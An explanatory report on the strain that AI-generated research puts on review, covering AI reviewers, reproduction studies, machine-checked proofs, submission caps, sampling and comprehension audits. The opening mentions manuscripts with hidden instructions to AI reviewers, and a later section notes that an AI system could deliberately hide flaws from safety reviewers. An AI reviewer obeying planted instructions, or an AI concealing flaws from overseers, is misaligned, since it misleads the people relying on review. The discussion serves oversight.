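Authors can also learn what earns a good review from an AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* discusses public manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and experiments in which authors' changes improved an AI reviewer's verdict without improving the evidence. A human referee reads a paper once or twice, but an author with access to an AI reviewer can revise and resubmit until it raises no objections. An AI agent could repeat that cycle hundreds of times in a night. Tests on ordinary papers, such as those at AAAI, may therefore overstate how well an AI reviewer will work once people and agents have adapted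 to it.

### Reproducing published results

The answer is clearer for some parts of review than for others. One of the clearer cases is computational reproduction, in which a reviewer runs a study's code on its data to check whether they produce the published numbers. This costs an average of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals, according to *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026).

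Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published social science study. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some were led by AI. The AI-led teams were not supposed to read the article, code or data, and had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
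|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-led result is out of date. The events ran from February to November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 or GPT-4o through a chat window. Both models were far weaker than today's. Even then, Brodeur and colleagues regarded 37% as a lower bound on what a purpose-built system could do.

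AI agents have since become much better at this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats CORE-Bench, a standard test of reproducing published results, as essentially solved, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), an AI system rebuilt the analysis of a 1996 study about as well as a human team that had spent roughly 45 hours on it. The original article left some choices unclear, such as how to construct its measure of racism, and the human team noticed the danger that a replicator could keep trying different versions until the numbers matched.

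The AI-assisted teams' results may be more relevant now. These teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People with an assistant may look less closely, or feel less responsible for what they miss. A better assistant would find more errors, but people might also trust it more. This matters because most plans for AI review put a person in charge of the AI reviewer and rely on that person to notice what it misses.

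### Machine-checked proof

The strongest case for automated review is a proof checker such as Lean, because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. The quality of the writing doesn't affect the result, and neither do the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. A laboratory can also check thousands of proofs at once by buying more computers.

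A recent example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a low-degree polynomial takes only +1 or −1 as inputs, and its output stays between 0 and 1 but varies a lot, then at least one input must substantially influence the output. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model.

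The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson (2026), one of the two people the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

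The certificate settles whether the steps are valid. Several questions remain for people:

- Does the formal statement match the conjecture? If the Lean file defined "influence" wrongly, the kernel would certify a different theorem.
- Does the result imply what people say it implies about quantum computers? Lean can check this only if someone has formalised that argument too.
- Is the result new, and have its authors credited the earlier work it depends on?
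- Why is it true, and where else might the method work?

Checking a theorem's statement is usually much quicker than checking its proof, since the statement and its definitions may fill one page while the proof fills a hundred. But checking the statement requires someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean, as the AI solutions to Erdős's problems showed.

Most research can't use this method. A program can be proved correct only against a precise description of what it should do, and someone has to write that description correctly. An experiment depends on facts about the world that no proof can supply. The claim "this test detects deceptive models" is not yet a mathematical statement, so alignment researchers still need reviewers who can judge evidence.

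### Reviewing the reviewers

Outside formal proof, people still have to find out whether AI reviewers are any good. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating reviews of just 82 papers. Some papers had two raters, so there were 109 sets of ratings, each taking about 4.3 hours. A set usually covered three human and three AI reviews, or about 45 minutes per review.

At that rate, checking every AI review at AAAI-26 would take about 17,000 hours, or eight to nine years of one person's work. The total would probably be higher, because the scientists had to understand each paper only once to judge six reviews of it. A person checking a single AI review might need close to the two hours that a full conference review takes, and would then save almost no time.

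Even a 45-minute check gives growing organisations only temporary relief. In the invented laboratory, where the review time available per report halves every six months, replacing an eight-hour human review with a 45-minute check of an AI review would postpone the shortage by about 20 months.

Instead of checking each review, a laboratory could test its AI reviewers as a group. If it repeated the 469-hour study for every important new model, perhaps four times a year, it would need about 1,900 expert hours a year, or roughly one full-time person. The number of hours wouldn't grow with output, which makes this approach far more practical. But the hours would have to come from specialists in many fields, and the result would be an average. The laboratory would know that about one in seven criticisms was wrong, but not which ones.

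AI could also take over some of this grading. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time and on significance 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists at about the same rates, 88% and 57%. That makes it a reasonable substitute for a second human rater on average, but the scientists and the model rated only criticisms that a reviewer had already made, so their ratings could not reveal an error that every reviewer had missed.

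To find those errors, an expert has to review the original work without seeing the AI's verdict and then compare the two verdicts. That takes as long as an ordinary human review. At eight hours a report, 20 such reviews a month would occupy one full-time person, and if output kept growing, those 20 would cover a smaller share of it every month.

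## Can limits, sampling and audits keep human review meaningful?

If neither people nor AI systems can review everything well, an organisation can try to make better use of its human reviewers' time by limiting how much work comes in, reviewing only a sample, or testing whether the people who approve AI-written work understand it. Research funders and publishers have already tried limits on a large scale.

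### arXiv's cap on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. It had received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limits as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

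arXiv doesn't referee papers. About 300 volunteer moderators check that submissions meet minimum standards, according to Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*. That is about 135 papers each in September, or more than 22 hours of unpaid work a month even at ten minutes a paper. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who blamed a fairly small share of authors for sending in many poor papers. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. In the previous year arXiv had already restricted review articles in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and introduced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work.

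Submissions to arXiv rose despite the cap, reaching 42,152 in October, another record and 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, and one month is too short to judge it. But its effect is likely to be small, because few people reach the limit. In mathematics, only about one author in 200 had ten or more submissions in the first eight months of 2026, when the cap would have allowed 16. The total can also keep growing as more people submit. About 21,000 people using their full allowance could have submitted all of October's papers.

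The cap counts only the person who submits a paper, not the co-authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, points out that paper mills, which produce worthless papers for profit, can do this too. The cap also delays a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. Avasthi also worries that authors will hold back negative results and small findings, which journals seldom want and preprint servers are well suited to sharing.

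Avasthi would rather have machines sort the papers. Those that come with their data, code and a record of what AI did would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This would save moderators some time, and a convincing trail of evidence is harder to fake than a paper. But the trail shows only that someone did the work, and agents can run thousands of real but pointless experiments and keep perfect records of them.

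Cutts defends slowing down because publishing more is not the same as learning more, and compares the cap to a penpal app that delays each letter. The delay ruled out quick follow-ups, so Cutts thought harder about what to write. Authors often know which of their papers is weakest, and a cap can similarly give them a reason not to submit it, since it would use up a place. This draws on knowledge the moderators don't have and takes none of their time. It works less well when the author hasn't read the papers either.

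### The NIH's cap on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, introduced a similar limit a year earlier. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). It also rejects applications that AI has substantially written. The limit covers people who lead a project jointly, according to a University of Maryland, Baltimore memo to research staff, *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), so it is harder to avoid than arXiv's. The agency acted after one investigator submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, according to Almeida's *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (2026).

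Three reviewers each write a critique of every application, so cutting that investigator from 40 applications to six would save 102 critiques. But total applications kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 meetings of the councils that advise on funding. By September, the agency already had more than 35,000 for the January 2027 meetings, with the small-business deadlines still to come. It told most review panels to discuss only 30–35% of applications, instead of the usual half or so. If every panel did this with 35,000 applications, they would discuss 10,500 to 12,250 instead of about 17,500. This is another case of full coverage with less depth, since every application would still get three critiques.

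The cap did not bring the number of applications within reviewers' capacity, but these figures don't prove that it failed. The NIH first cut back discussion to catch up on meetings missed during a government shutdown, and scientists may apply more often when they think grants are harder to win.

A limit per person stops one person from taking up a large share of the reviewers' time, but to protect the depth of review, an organisation has to limit the total number of reports it accepts. The group in the opening example, which could fully review 15 of its 100 monthly reports, would accept only 15 a month until it had more reviewers. Its researchers would have to decide which ones deserved review. Some of the other 85 would be good, and the group would have to do without them or use them unreviewed. If it used them unreviewed, the limit would have achieved nothing.

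### Submission fees

A submission fee discourages weak papers without capping the number of submissions. Many economics and finance journals already charge one. If publication is worth $2,000 to an author and formatting a paper costs $20, submitting is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 1%. Adding a $180 fee raises that threshold to 10%. In Achim's model of peer review, fees that rise with a project's scope can also help editors tell strong researchers from weak ones again.

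A submission fee could pay reviewers, as long as the field has more qualified people to attract. Three reviewers working two hours each at $100 an hour would cost $600 a paper. That is a serious obstacle for a student in a poor country, but a minor expense for a company that has spent thousands of dollars on computing for the paper. Waivers for poorer authors would help, although they would attract some of the people the fee was meant to deter. A journal could instead refund the fee for every paper that met a minimum standard, including those it rejected, so an honest author would usually lose nothing.

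A laboratory could give each team an allowance of review hours instead of charging it money for review. Each team would decide which of its agents' results to submit. Teams that checked their results before submitting them would waste fewer hours. This would probably work best if managers also stopped teams from relying on unreviewed results.

### Can one laboratory slow down while its rivals don't?

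A journal that limits submissions loses little if another journal accepts more, but an AI company that limits its own research may lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to deal with this. It would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Bodkin and colleagues cite an earlier proposal for a compulsory delay of this kind from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Anthropic is also trying a voluntary 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

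A company that waits to use a new model while a rival doesn't will fall further behind the more the model speeds up research. Suppose the model makes research 1.5 times as fast and the company waits 75 days. In that time, the rival does 112.5 days' worth of work at the old speed, while the company does 75. The company would then need 25 days with the model to reach where the rival was when the wait ended. If the model makes research three times as fast, it would need 50 days. Companies will therefore be more tempted to skip the wait as models improve, even though that is when reviewers need the time most.

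If every company has to wait, none loses ground to the others, but a national law wouldn't bind companies abroad. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can afford risk assessments and outside testing more easily than small ones, but the wait itself is harder to explain as regulatory capture because it would set back the companies with the strongest models most.

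Some evidence suggests that one company can do little on its own to slow AI as a whole. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay could still be valuable to Anthropic's own reviewers, because it keeps their workload from jumping in the meantime. But existing models continue to produce research, so the reviewers will catch up only if they can already review more each week than those models produce.

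### How large a sample would it take?

A laboratory that reviews only a sample of its output accepts that nobody will read most of it. The most damaging flaws in AI research may be much rarer and harder to recognise than the defective fuses that wartime inspectors sampled for.

Suppose a share p of reports contain a serious flaw, and a reviewer who reads one of them has a probability d of noticing it. Reading one random report then reveals a flaw with probability p × d, and reveals nothing with probability 1 − pd. If the reports and reviews are independent, the probability that n of them all reveal nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one flaw is therefore:

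1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one flawed report, reviewers must read n randomly chosen reports, where n is at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − pd), or roughly 3 ÷ (pd). Here p is the share of reports that are flawed, and d is the chance that a reviewer notices the flaw in a flawed report. If one report in 1,000 is flawed and reviewers notice the flaw in half of the flawed reports they read, they must read 5,990 reports. At eight hours each, that is about 48,000 hours, or 24 working years for one person.

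| Share of reports with a serious flaw | Reviews needed if reviewers notice every flaw | Reviews needed if they notice half | Hours needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 472 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 4,784 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 47,920 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 | 479,312 |

Half is a generous estimate, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers noticed only about a third of the major errors in their test papers. At that rate, the number of reviews rises from 5,990 to 8,986.

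As with the fuses, the same sample of 5,990 would do for 100,000 reports or for a million. But it would only alert the laboratory to a problem, not find most of the flawed reports. Among 100,000 reports, 100 would be flawed, and the reviewers could expect to catch about three of them. The rest would stay in use.

A clean result also offers limited reassurance. If reviewers who notice half of all flaws read 200 reports and find none, up to 3% of all reports could still be flawed, at 95% confidence. Those 200 reviews would take 1,600 hours.

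#### Choosing the most important work

Choosing reports at random wastes reviewers' time if some flaws do far more harm than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 reports will shape the next model, and a flaw in one of them does 100 times as much harm as a flaw elsewhere. If the flaw rate is the same throughout, one of the 1,000 is flawed and so are 99 of the rest, so the important reports account for about half of the expected harm. Since reviewers notice half of the flaws, reviewing all 1,000 would prevent about a quarter of the total harm, while reviewing 1,000 chosen at random would prevent about 0.5%.

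Choosing reports to review by importance makes sense when the laboratory wants to prevent harm. If it wants to know how common flaws are, it needs a random sample, because important reports probably get more care and may have fewer flaws than other reports. Random sampling also protects against mistakes about what is important. A manager might not have given high priority to the report from the agent that wrongly concluded that no detector could exist, because it reported a failure. The laboratory could sensibly spend most of its review hours on important work and reserve some for random checks.

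#### Hidden and clustered flaws

The formula assumes that d is the same for every flaw. If reviewers can't recognise half of the flaws, d is zero for those, and no sample is large enough to find one. A laboratory might double its sample to make up for the lower average detection rate and feel as confident as before, but the extra reviews would only help it find flaws that reviewers can recognise. This is a particular problem in safety research, where an AI system could deliberately hide a flaw from its reviewers. Planting known errors gives an estimate of d, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

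Flaws also tend to have common causes, such as a faulty dataset or a mistake in shared code. Suppose the 100,000 reports come from 1,000 projects of 100 reports each, and all 100 flawed reports belong to one project. Reviewers would save time by reading whole projects, because they would have fewer projects' backgrounds to learn. But if they read 60 whole projects chosen at random, or 6,000 reports, they have only a 6% chance of including the flawed project. If they spread the 6,000 reports evenly across all the projects, they will probably read about six from the flawed one.

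Spreading the sample solves only part of the problem, because if all six reports share a flaw, a reviewer who misses it in one may miss it in the rest. In the extreme case, where reviewers recognise the flaw either in every report or in none, the chance of catching it drops from about 95% to 50%. One benefit of clusters is that a reviewer who finds the flaw can trace it to its source and correct 100 reports at once.

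### Testing whether people understand the work

Comprehension audits, proposed by Bodkin and colleagues, test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand what they have approved.

Each audit would cover one research contribution, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. The auditors would be outside experts who work inside the company for months and follow its projects. Within a fixed budget, they would choose what to audit partly at random and partly by importance, novelty or signs of trouble, such as a team that has stopped commenting on its agents' code. They would study the work before telling the team, and could drop the audit at that point if they saw good evidence of understanding, unless they had selected the work at random.

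The team would then get short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long and similar to a doctoral oral exam. Team members would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They could use AI to find a file or display a chart, but not to work out an answer. The auditors would look for evidence that someone understood the work when the team approved it, so team members would have to point out anything they had learned since.

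At least one member would have to give an adequate answer on each important aspect, but no single person would need to know everything. The standard is strictest for the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process. It is lower for findings and their analysis, and nobody has to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already knows. The possible grades are pass, conditional pass with improvements due by a deadline, and fail. One critical gap is enough to fail.

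After a failure, the company would have to stop developing the contribution and withhold any system that depended on it, even from internal use, until the auditors confirmed that the team had fixed the problems. These restrictions would stay in place during an appeal and would also apply to a team that never held the meeting. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases.

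The audit therefore limits output as well as checking it. If someone needs ten hours to understand a contribution well enough to pass the audit, and has 20 hours a week for it, they can vouch for about 100 contributions a year. A company that took the audits seriously would have to hold its agents to that pace or make their work easier to understand.

The audits need only small samples because they are meant to detect widespread failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. At a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance. These figures assume that auditors never pass a contribution that should fail. If auditors caught only half of the failures, they would need 45 audits instead of 22 for the same 90% chance.

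### What nobody has tested

No AI company has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. Each audit would take about 52 hours in total, as long as six to seven ordinary eight-hour reviews, although a contribution can be much larger than a single report. The pilot would test whether two auditors usually give the same grades, with a target of 90% agreement, and whether the timetable is realistic.

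The pilot would not test the most important feature, because a failure wouldn't oblige the company to stop anything. It also couldn't settle whether the audits work. If nearly every team passed, the teams might understand their work very well, or the questions might be too easy.

People could also learn to pass, though short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make cramming harder. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to promise that nobody will suffer personally for failing. That promise may be hard to keep, because a failure could delay a major release and coworkers would know whose team had caused it.

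The auditors may also hesitate to fail an important project if the company pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that someone other than the company should choose the auditors, and that the law should eventually require the audits so that competitors can't gain by weakening them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested.

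### The same hours, spent three ways

A laboratory that produces 100,000 reports a year, 100 of them seriously flawed, could spend 48,000 expert hours in any of these ways. As before, we assume that reviewers notice half of the flaws in the work they review.

| | Limit output and review everything | Use everything and review a random sample | Audit people's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hours cover | 5,990 reports | 5,990 reports | About 900 contributions |
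| Reports in use | 5,990 | 100,000 | As many as the staff can understand |
| Flaws caught | About 3 | About 3 | Unknown |
| Flaws still in use | About 3 | About 97 | Unknown |

The reviewers catch the same number of flaws in the first two columns. The limit is safer because it keeps the other 94,000 reports out of use, but almost all of those reports are sound. A laboratory might accept that loss for research that affects the safety of its next model, but not for a tool that draws charts.

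It would be hard to find enough reviewer hours quickly. If each reviewer could spend 30 hours a week on the work, reviewing 5,990 reports during a 90-day wait would take about 125 reviewers. With a 60-day wait, it would take about 185.

Comprehension audits might reveal the largest failure, a laboratory whose staff no longer know what their systems are doing. Twenty-two audits would take 1,150 hours, a small fraction of this time. But a team could pass despite a mistake that its members understand and agree with. Bodkin and colleagues say that an error of scientific judgment is not a failure of comprehension, so the auditors would mention it in their recommendations without necessarily failing the team. For example, the engineers who filled the Apollo 1 cabin with pure oxygen could have explained how the system worked and why they had chosen it.
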